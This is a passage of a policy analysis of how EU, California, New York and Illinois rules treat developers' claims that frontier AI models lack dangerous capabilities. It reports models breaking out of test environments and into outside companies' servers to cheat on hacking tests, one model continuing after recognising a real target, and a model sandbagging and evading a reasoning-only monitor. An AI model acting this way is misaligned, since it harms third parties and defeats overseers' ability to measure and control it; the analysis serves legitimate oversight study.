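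Some facts also reach the public late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months, as Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. This affects the separate case for models that can help with known weapons, but not the claim that a model is below CB-2, which does not depend on filters. It also supports GovAI's reservation about Anthropic's risk reports, which GovAI values for their transparency but which "still largely rely on self-reporting".

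### Official guidance on what is enough

The Commission has published little on how much detail a Model Report needs. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside testers. The Model Report must explain the developer's choice of evaluator, and the workshop report could help with that explanation. Mätzler describes extra questions in the AI Office's first information requests, and these may also show providers what the office expects before the public finds out.

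The closest thing to an official commentary is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026. It interprets a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each rule, then compares the rules with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist. As of early December 2026, there are no known companion studies on Commitments 3, 4 or 7, which cover risk analysis, acceptable risk and Model Reports.

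The study is still somewhat useful for Model Reports. Commitment 8 separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, monitor it and provide assurance about it. If a Model Report shows that the head of product alone judged a model to be below a threshold, the AI Office would have good reason to ask what the people in the other roles did.

The study's method also suggests that the conditions a developer lists must be specific enough to monitor. The ordinary meaning of the words might allow vague conditions, but the surrounding text treats a condition coming true as a reason to update the report, which works only if the developer can tell when that has happened. The Code's recitals also call for an interpretation that helps to assess and reduce risk. Proportionality, which the study also considers, would allow a shorter list for a model far below every threshold than for one like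 Mythos 5.1, which its developer places below the threshold "with some uncertainty".

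## Self-assessed catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois also leave developers to assess their own models. Their laws mostly govern what a developer must publish and contain almost nothing on how it must test. Most of the wording in the New York and Illinois statutes comes from California's.

### The two documents California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, the companies above both the 10^26 computation threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Each must publish a frontier AI framework, and a transparency report for each new model.

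The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Five of them bear directly on inability claims:

- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
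- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices

A developer must therefore explain its thresholds, but it can set them at any level and choose what to measure. It must also describe its approach to using outside experts, but it doesn't have to commit to using them. OpenAI, for example, writes in its framework only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

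The developer must publish the transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, or at the same time. Every frontier developer has to include some basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

- the catastrophic risk assessments they conducted under their framework
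- the results
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model above the computation threshold without publishing anything about its dangerous capabilities. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that their models might later pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

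A developer can put all this information in a larger document, such as a system card, instead of a separate report. This avoids duplicate work, but readers may have to search a very long document for the parts the law requires.

The framework also determines when a modified model needs a new report, because it must describe how the developer decides whether a change is substantial. A company could reasonably treat a minor bug fix as insubstantial. It is less clear how to treat a version with the same weights but much more computing time for each answer, which could raise the model's scores on dangerous tasks.

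### The risks that count

The statutory definition of catastrophic risk has exclusions that narrow what a developer needs to rule out. A developer can disregard the risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This covers information in a textbook, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot. The 2021 and 2023 baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic use have a similar effect.

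Other parts of the definition make it easier to claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The weapons route covers only "expert-level assistance", so a developer could conclude that a model giving novices useful but less than expert help falls outside the definition. The deaths, injuries or damage must also arise from a single incident. If a thousand separate hacks each did $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no single incident came near the $1 billion threshold.

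### What the EU Code requires and California does not

| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Rigorous, state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones | No set method |
| Elicitation | At least state of the art; must match likely attackers and expected use | No standard |
| Allowance for error | A safety margin | None required |
| Condition for release | The developer has found the risks acceptable | The developer has published its report |
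| Support for the conclusion | Detailed justification and evidence, sent to the AI Office | Public summaries |
| New evidence after release | A fresh assessment and an updated report if the justification no longer holds | No duty to update the transparency report unless the developer releases a new or substantially modified model |

The invented hacking test from earlier, in which refusals, crashes and a small token limit spoiled 29 of 40 attempts, shows how much this matters. In California, the developer's transparency report could contain this:

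> We tested the model on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It did not reach our threshold for catastrophic cyber risk. No third-party evaluators took part.

These three sentences arguably cover the assessment, the result and the involvement of outsiders. They include no score and omit the fact that the model had a fair attempt at only 11 tasks. The statute does not define "summary", and no court is known to have decided how much detail a summary needs.

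SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer might not qualify for that exception if its engineers had read the logs before it published the report.

The requirement that developers describe how their frameworks incorporate standards and best practices could indirectly introduce a testing standard, but so far it has added little. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among its influences. Both are general guides to managing AI risk, and neither specifies how many attempts a tester should give a model at a hacking task.

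### A framework binds the company that wrote it

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. This is the law's most demanding requirement for claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because it makes a company's promises about testing legally binding.

OpenAI uses one framework for both California and the EU. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, and refers to "state-of-the-art evaluations" and "appropriate safety margins". California's legislature required none of this, but OpenAI must now honor these commitments there because it published them in its California framework. Some of the Code's requirements therefore apply to OpenAI in California through its own framework.

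OpenAI commits to updating a report when the case for a model's safety is materially undermined, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act.

The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. If a developer promises ten attempts at every task after fine-tuning, anyone with the test logs can check whether it made them. A breach of a promise to use "appropriate" margins or to reach a "holistic judgment" is much harder to prove. A cautious legal department would therefore prefer the vaguer wording, even if the safety team would rather publish the number.

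The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. As written, this could allow a developer to raise a threshold, release a model that exceeds the old threshold, and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. Having to justify the change publicly is some deterrent, but people would already be using the model by then.

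### Redactions

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some redactions are sensible. Publishing the questions from a test on biological weapons could help an attacker and would let future models learn the answers in training. Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to assess, because a company's best methods for drawing out a model's abilities may be commercially valuable, but readers need to know about those methods to judge a negative result.

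These redaction rules apply only to information the developer included in the document. If a summary omits how many attempts the model had, this provision doesn't require the developer to explain the omission or preserve the number. A short summary can therefore leave a weaker record than a long, heavily redacted one.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card as a transparency report

In its framework, OpenAI equates transparency reports under California law with its EU Model Reports, and it publishes details of the same assessments in system cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, covers the subjects that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI concludes that Astra did not reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, and that the company did not need to treat the model as "Critical" for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI treated Astra as High in that category and as Critical in cybersecurity.

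For High, the lower level, OpenAI ran four biology tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set an indicative score for each. Astra exceeded that score on three of the tests. The results below are for the virology, protocol and tacit knowledge tests. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that specialists rarely write down.

| Test | Indicative score | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
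|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or deliberately limited its answers to another 16. OpenAI cautiously counted those 16 as successes, which put the model above the threshold, though it would have been below if they had counted as failures. OpenAI published both figures. SB 53 would have allowed it to count the 16 as failures and did not expressly require it to publish either figure.

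The Critical level closely matches the highest weapons tier in OpenAI's framework, which mainly concerns novel threats. OpenAI believes that the obstacles to reaching it include coming up with new ideas and designing new pathogens. It tested Astra on four prediction tasks:

- how well variants of a virus's protein shell package their contents
- how single changes to a protein affect its function
- which coronavirus spike proteins can enter which cells
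- which mutations will appear as bacterial viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA) evolve together

Astra did not exceed the Critical threshold on any of these, and OpenAI concluded from this that the model was below Critical.

Readers can find gaps in this reasoning only because OpenAI explained it. All four tasks concern biological design, so they do not directly test whether the model can devise a new kind of threat. The inference is still sound if an attacker needs the design skills that Astra lacks. But predicting how a given protein will behave is only part of designing a new one, and a low score on these tasks might not rule out useful help with the rest. OpenAI also uses its biology results as the indicator for the whole category, including chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it provides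 little evidence about the model's abilities in chemistry.

OpenAI also changed its tests for this level, retiring two of the three earlier ones and adding three that it considers more relevant to real threats. Although the statute did not expressly require it, OpenAI reported results from the retired tests one last time, so readers could see what the change left out.

The law required OpenAI to publish far less than it did. For biology, OpenAI could have named the tests in general terms and reported that Astra was below Critical. For self-improvement, the one-sentence conclusion in the card's overview and a line describing the assessment would probably have been enough. OpenAI also warned readers that its results are a "lower bound" on what the model might do with more prompting, fine-tuning or time, which the law did not require.

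SB 53 does not mention sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) either, but OpenAI published the figures behind its finding that Astra could sandbag undetected. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This passage is among the most useful in the card for assessing a conclusion that a model falls below a threshold.

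The law requires the developer to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. UK AISI contributed four tests of abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring, but according to the card, it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent. A developer could probably satisfy the statute by naming only the evaluator and the subject of its tests. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific helped create biology tests, which is a much smaller role than evaluating the model. A summary that listed all three organisations as "partners" would hide that difference.

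SB 53 asks for assessments conducted under the developer's frontier AI framework. OpenAI's California framework uses numbered tiers, but the Astra card states its conclusions in the levels of the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The definitions are close enough to translate for biological weapons. They differ more for loss of control, the category that includes self-improvement in the California framework. Tier 2 in that category describes a model that broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra's rating below High for self-improvement therefore does not establish whether it is in Tier 2.

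The card's evidence on this is mixed. Astra often evaded monitors that had access only to its reasoning, but in one test a monitor with access to everything caught every successful attack. OpenAI calls its loss of control tiers exploratory, except those for risks related to self-improvement, so the mismatch may reflect unfinished work. The mismatch still makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company followed the framework that binds it.

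### New York's move from a release rule to disclosure

New York's legislature first chose a stricter approach. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a developer wrongly claimed that its model lacked a dangerous capability, releasing the model could have been illegal. But to comply, a developer would have had to predict what a court would later consider unreasonable.

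The RAISE Act as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and report to the attorney general every year, but lawmakers removed this before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, was introduced on 6 January 2026 and that the governor signed it on 27 March. The bill replaced the 2025 text with one that follows California's very closely, with the same ten subjects for the framework, the same contents for the transparency report, and the same rules on system cards, redactions and annual review. It also removed the ban on risky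 deployment. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" capability thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This small difference could matter, because a general statement of principles would be harder to defend in New York. Most companies will probably use one framework for both states, so New York's stricter wording could also improve the framework that Californians read.

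The amended act also creates an office to implement the law within the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. California has no such office for its own law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department will publish an annual report from January 2028. The act requires this report to include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could use it to comment on how developers support their capability findings.

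The office's power to make rules may be more important. It can adopt regulations to implement the act, and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. This power seems broad enough to make developers publish their test scores, the number of attempts the model had and any safety margin they used. Its power to prescribe a test method or require that risks be acceptable before release is more doubtful, because the additional requirements the act mentions concern information.

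New York makes one document a condition of operating in the state. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the developer must renew it every two years or when the information materially changes. None of this information concerns what the model can do, so a developer with a statement on file might be complying with the law even if its safety case is poor.

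The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", which could allow the office to ask for more than the act specifically lists. But the listed items are all corporate details, so a company could reasonably argue that the office cannot use the statement to demand its capability tests.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois restored the independent audit requirement that New York had dropped. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The act was SB 315 and is now Public Act 104-0538.

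The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from that date, while the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The act gives no separate start date for the transparency report, so that duty appears to begin in 2027. A large developer's report would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though such developers already need a framework for California.

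The framework and transparency report otherwise match California's, but large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help researchers who want to compare dozens of models. It will not help them much if the summaries contain only conclusions such as "below threshold", because a computer can't check those from the summary alone.

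Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The auditor must have access to relevant technical expertise. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking.

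The auditor's report must cover, among other things, whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

Under the act, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework and published what the law requires. The auditor does not have to test the model again or decide for itself whether the model is below a threshold. The auditor's right to "materials" might not include access to the model.

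How much an audit reveals depends on how specific the developer's framework is. Suppose the developer of the failed hacking test had promised in its framework to remove all filters and allow ten attempts at each task. An auditor who checked the logs would find that the developer had left the filters on and allowed one attempt, and would have to report it. If the developer had promised only to "evaluate cyber capabilities using appropriate methods", the auditor could struggle to identify a deviation, even though the test and its misleading score were the same.

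The section that an auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor one way to get closer to the capability finding. To check compliance with the ban, the auditor might have to ask whether the developer had reasonable grounds to announce that its model was below a threshold. The auditor would then find it hard to overlook a conclusion that rested on 14 refusals and three software crashes. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor could approve a careful conclusion that later proved wrong. How far auditors will go is unknown, since the first audits are more than a year away.

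The Illinois audit verifies the procedure a developer uses to determine that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but leaves the finding to the developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is accurate only for compliance.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
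| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" thresholds | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" thresholds |
| Format of risk summaries | Any, including a system card | Any, including a system card | Machine-readable, and may be part of a system card |
| Power to require more information about capabilities | None in the act | Yes, through rules made by the new office | No general power in the act |
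| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Annual independent audit | None | None | From 2028, covering compliance |

### Whether publication is enough

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws together to be a national standard in practice, because the developers of the most advanced models operate in these states as well as in the rest of the country. If that is right, public disclosure is now the main way American law deals with claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

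Its supporters can point out that readers learn from comparing successive reports. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* of July 2026, OpenAI judged its models to be below Critical for cybersecurity because they could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but fell short when they had to operate autonomously. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and in September it found that Astra had them. Together, the three statements show that a below-threshold conclusion for one model offered little reassurance about the next. Because the July card gave a specific reason, a researcher who later got one of those models to complete an attack on its own could also show that the finding was mistaken.

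OpenAI published system cards long before SB 53, so this record is not entirely due to the law. The law has more effect on companies that would otherwise publish little, and it makes it harder for the more open companies to stop publishing.

Flexibility is another argument for the approach. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it lets developers choose how to implement their safety measures. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level in biology because models may already score near the maximum. If California had written those tests into law in 2025, developers might now be running them mainly to satisfy the statute. This is a good reason not to name particular tests, but it does not justify having no standard. The EU Code, for example, requires state-of-the-art testing without naming any benchmark.

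The main weakness is that a developer may be able to comply by reporting little more than its conclusion. California's legislature found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but let each developer choose its own thresholds, tests and level of detail. Readers can compare two companies' conclusions only if they know how each defined its threshold and scored its tests.

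The law may even reward developers for disclosing less. A company that publishes its scores, methods and doubts gives critics material to use against it, and each specific promise in its framework is one it could break. It would take fewer risks by publishing three sentences, at least until someone showed that they were misleading.

New York's new office could correct much of this without choosing a test or a threshold. Whenever developers conclude that a model is below a threshold, it could require them to report the score, the threshold, the number of attempts, the model version tested and how they counted refusals. OpenAI already publishes some of these details for its biology tests, so the rule would require the most change from the companies that now disclose least.

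## Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model inside the company before they sell it, and some models never go on sale. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Most of the duties described so far, including the EU Model Report and the states' public transparency reports, are due only when a model reaches customers. A developer that decides an internal model lacks a dangerous ability may therefore not have to convince anyone outside the company.

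In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Lawyers and officials have since disagreed about whether the AI Act covers what happened.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported that the models did this to cheat on the test. OpenAI was trying to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, so it had switched off the filters that protect its released products.

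The Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the research model did most of the damage and that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

OpenAI's July system card had placed Sol below Critical for cybersecurity because it was weak at operating autonomously. The incident weakens that reason, because Sol's agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private data. OpenAI also concluded that "theoretical capabilities" seen in UK AISI's tests of models such as Sol apply in the real world. The incident does not refute the rating, since Critical is a high bar and Sol played the smaller part.

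There is no known public finding for the research model. The test was one way OpenAI would have learned what the model could do.

OpenAI had also relied on the claim, which developers seldom write down, that the model could not get out of its sealed test environment. Such an environment is safe only if that claim is true, and a hacking test measures an ability close to the one a model would need to get out. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but it also had evidence that containment was failing. Axios reports that a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

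The test scores would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those failures could have been mistaken for evidence of a limit on the models' hacking ability. But 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Agents stuck on their tasks looked for answers in the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, and breaking in did not raise their scores.

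The safeguards on OpenAI's products offered no protection against attacks on infrastructure during one internal test, because the company had not extended those safeguards to all its internal tests. It later found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to make such attacks in this test by a factor of more than 100. An argument that safeguards make a product safe may therefore not apply to the same model during internal testing.

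### Anthropic and three outside organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which showed that three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with had not noticed the incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

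Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, were wrong about the test environment rather than the models. Both thought the environment had no internet connection, and Anthropic told the models so. The models used basic techniques against the organisations, so the incidents provide little evidence about the upper limit of their hacking ability. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

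The incidents are still a problem for anyone relying on a developer's internal assessments. Nobody checked a basic fact about the test for about three months, and the company investigated only after a competitor reported something similar. Anthropic says it tests a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of". For the same reason, a developer cannot assume during testing that a new model is too weak to do harm.

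### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The case against applying the Act to unreleased models starts with the Act's wording. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. The definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development done before a model or AI system goes on the market or into service. An AI system, in the Act's terms, is a working product or tool that may contain one or more models.

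Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to a Euronews article recounted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped from a test.

The Commission has taken a broader view. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and the AI Office has sent them requests for information. An anonymous Commission official accepted that the office would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the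 EU.

This reading would let the Commission act after the worst failures without supervising every experiment. But a developer's belief that a model cannot escape would become a legal matter only after the model had escaped. Coverage would also depend partly on luck, since the same model might have broken into a company with no European business.

Scannell's argument fits the research model better than it fits Sol. OpenAI's first report describes only the research model as "pre-release", and the company published Sol's system card the same month. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the exemption for work before release covers everything the model did in the test.

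### Internal use as distinct from testing

Pistillo examines a different situation, in which a company puts an unreleased model to work, for example by having it write code for the company's engineers. The argument that the Act covers this has several steps:

1. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. A model is of little use to staff until the company connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system.
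3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

Suppose a developer trains a model in California and gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on it. Under this argument, the model is on the EU market even though no customer can buy it. Even if only staff in California used the agent, the company might still be covered when the agent's output was used in Dublin.

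Recital 97 weakens this argument because it also excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion would probably cover a tool for booking meeting rooms but not a model that writes much of the code for the company's next product, though a developer could dispute how essential that model was.

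Article 2(6) adds another exception, for models and systems made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, comparing it to the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from product development. On this reading, a model trained to study how deception arises could be exempt, but one used to make training more efficient would not be. Pistillo admits that the distinction is unclear, since a scientific finding about training may be used in the next product.

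Even on Pistillo's reading, testing a model before internal use is arguably exempt, so that reading applies more clearly to a company's everyday use of a powerful model than to the incidents of summer 2026. Pistillo calls the whole question open, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

### What the Code asks during development

The Code's requirements depend less on a model's release. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risk across "the entire model lifecycle", and the requirement that risks be acceptable applies to using a model as well as selling it. The Code's glossary defines use to include use "by the Signatory or other actors", which covers use by the company's own staff.

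During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they set in their Frameworks. A trigger might be a certain amount of training computation, a new stage of development, or a decision to give more people access to the model or to give the model more tools. A low score on these tests is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but testing at these points at least means that someone has checked the model before it gets more users or tools.

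These duties are fairly clear for a model that the developer later sells, because the Code's recitals expressly include development before release. They are much less clear for a model that never goes on sale, such as OpenAI's research model. If the Act does not cover a model, a signatory can argue that the Code does not either. However, the Act does cover some activity before release, since the duty to notify the Commission of large models often applies before training begins.

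### Confidential summaries in California and New York

The American state laws explicitly cover internal models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The act requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than mainly development or evaluation. For models used internally, a large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The act does not list what a summary must contain.

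A developer could train a model, start using it and lose control of it in the three months between summaries. OpenAI began training its research models in May and June, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July.

New York's equivalent starts on 1 January 2027. Large developers will send summaries every three months to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office may share them with other agencies, including the state's attorney general. California's act expressly allows its office to pass on incident reports but has no similar provision for internal-use summaries.

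Both states keep the summaries confidential. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from its public records law. This is reasonable, because a thief might learn from a summary which unreleased model is worth stealing. But if a developer told the office in April that a model could not carry out an attack alone, and the model carried one out alone in July, the public could not compare the developer's claim with what happened.

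### A developer that has assessed nothing

California requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has not assessed internal use appears to have nothing to send. The act does not expressly require the developer to tell the office that it has made no assessment. A developer could also argue that a capability test done to prepare for release was not an assessment of internal use, and leave it out.

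The developer's own framework limits this freedom. If the developer promises in its framework to assess a model before staff use it extensively, skipping the assessment violates SB 53. A vaguer framework limits the developer less. A developer might promise to assess internal use "where appropriate" and then decide that an assessment was not appropriate for a research model with a few dozen users.

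The office therefore can't tell whether a developer that files nothing found no serious risk or never looked. A simple remedy would be to require developers to report each quarter, even when they have nothing to summarise, which internal models are above the computation threshold and whether they have assessed each one. New York's office could probably adopt such a rule.

Incident reports may not fill the gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but all but one of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and show materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that exploiting a security flaw is not deception.

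### Why the gap matters at the end of 2026

Leading developers now have internal models stronger than those they sell. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that in February and March 2026, the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. The law is least certain for these internal models, whose abilities developers have had the least time to measure. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

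Withholding a model from sale may reduce scrutiny of it. If the narrow reading of the Act is correct, a developer that withheld a model because of its risks could keep using it internally without having to give the AI Office an explanation. Withholding the model would make customers safer, but it might not protect the company's own systems or anyone those systems can reach.

It is also hard for outsiders to check what a developer says about a model they cannot use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society organisations, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results.

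A serious argument for leaving research alone is that developers have to run dangerous tests to learn what a model can do, so they could not follow a rule that required a complete assessment before any testing. They can still take precautions during testing, because these do not depend on the result. Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol during all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools. In August it extended the rule to all tool use by its Astra-class models on the grounds that they "may have cyber-critical capabilities", without waiting to establish that they did.

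## Independent evaluators and auditors

Of the rules described so far, only the EU Code requires someone outside both the company and the government to test a model before release. California and New York ask large developers to describe how they use third parties, and the Illinois audit will check compliance from 2028 without retesting any model. Outside testing is especially useful for checking a claim that a model lacks a capability, because the developer's staff may have missed one that a second team could find with other methods.

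### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a developer to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The external tests must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation. One organisation could cover several risks if it had expertise in each, so a team of hacking specialists would not be enough to evaluate biological weapons risk.

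A developer can skip independent evaluation for a risk on which its model is similarly safe or safer. It can also do so if it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In the invented hacking example, the model scored 49.7% with margins included, and the risk tier started at 50%. If the developer had found no external evaluator, a further allowance of more than 0.3 points would have put the model in the tier. The Code doesn't specify the size of this allowance, so the developer could argue for a tiny one.

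The exception is also loosely worded. A developer that found a good evaluator but could not agree on terms has arguably "failed to appoint" one. The developer must justify in the Model Report why it used the exception, and the AI Office could ask what terms it offered the evaluator.

A 20-day call for evaluators, followed by the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests, takes eight weeks. A company that releases models as quickly as Anthropic would therefore need standing arrangements with evaluators.

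### Who counts as qualified and independent

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They must also have adequate information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. To be independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its subsidiaries or associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

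Under this definition, an independent evaluator can take payment from a developer but cannot depend on it. A testing company that earns 2% of its income from a developer is probably independent, and one that earns 60% probably isn't, but the Code sets no cut-off between them.

The European Commission's AI Office is working out what evaluators should have to show when a provider engages them. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on this question, but not on the separate question of experts whom the Commission may appoint itself. Experts from 19 organisations attended on 15 July, and the office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission reports that the experts suggested clarifications to the system and also suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence.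 The office says its views may change.

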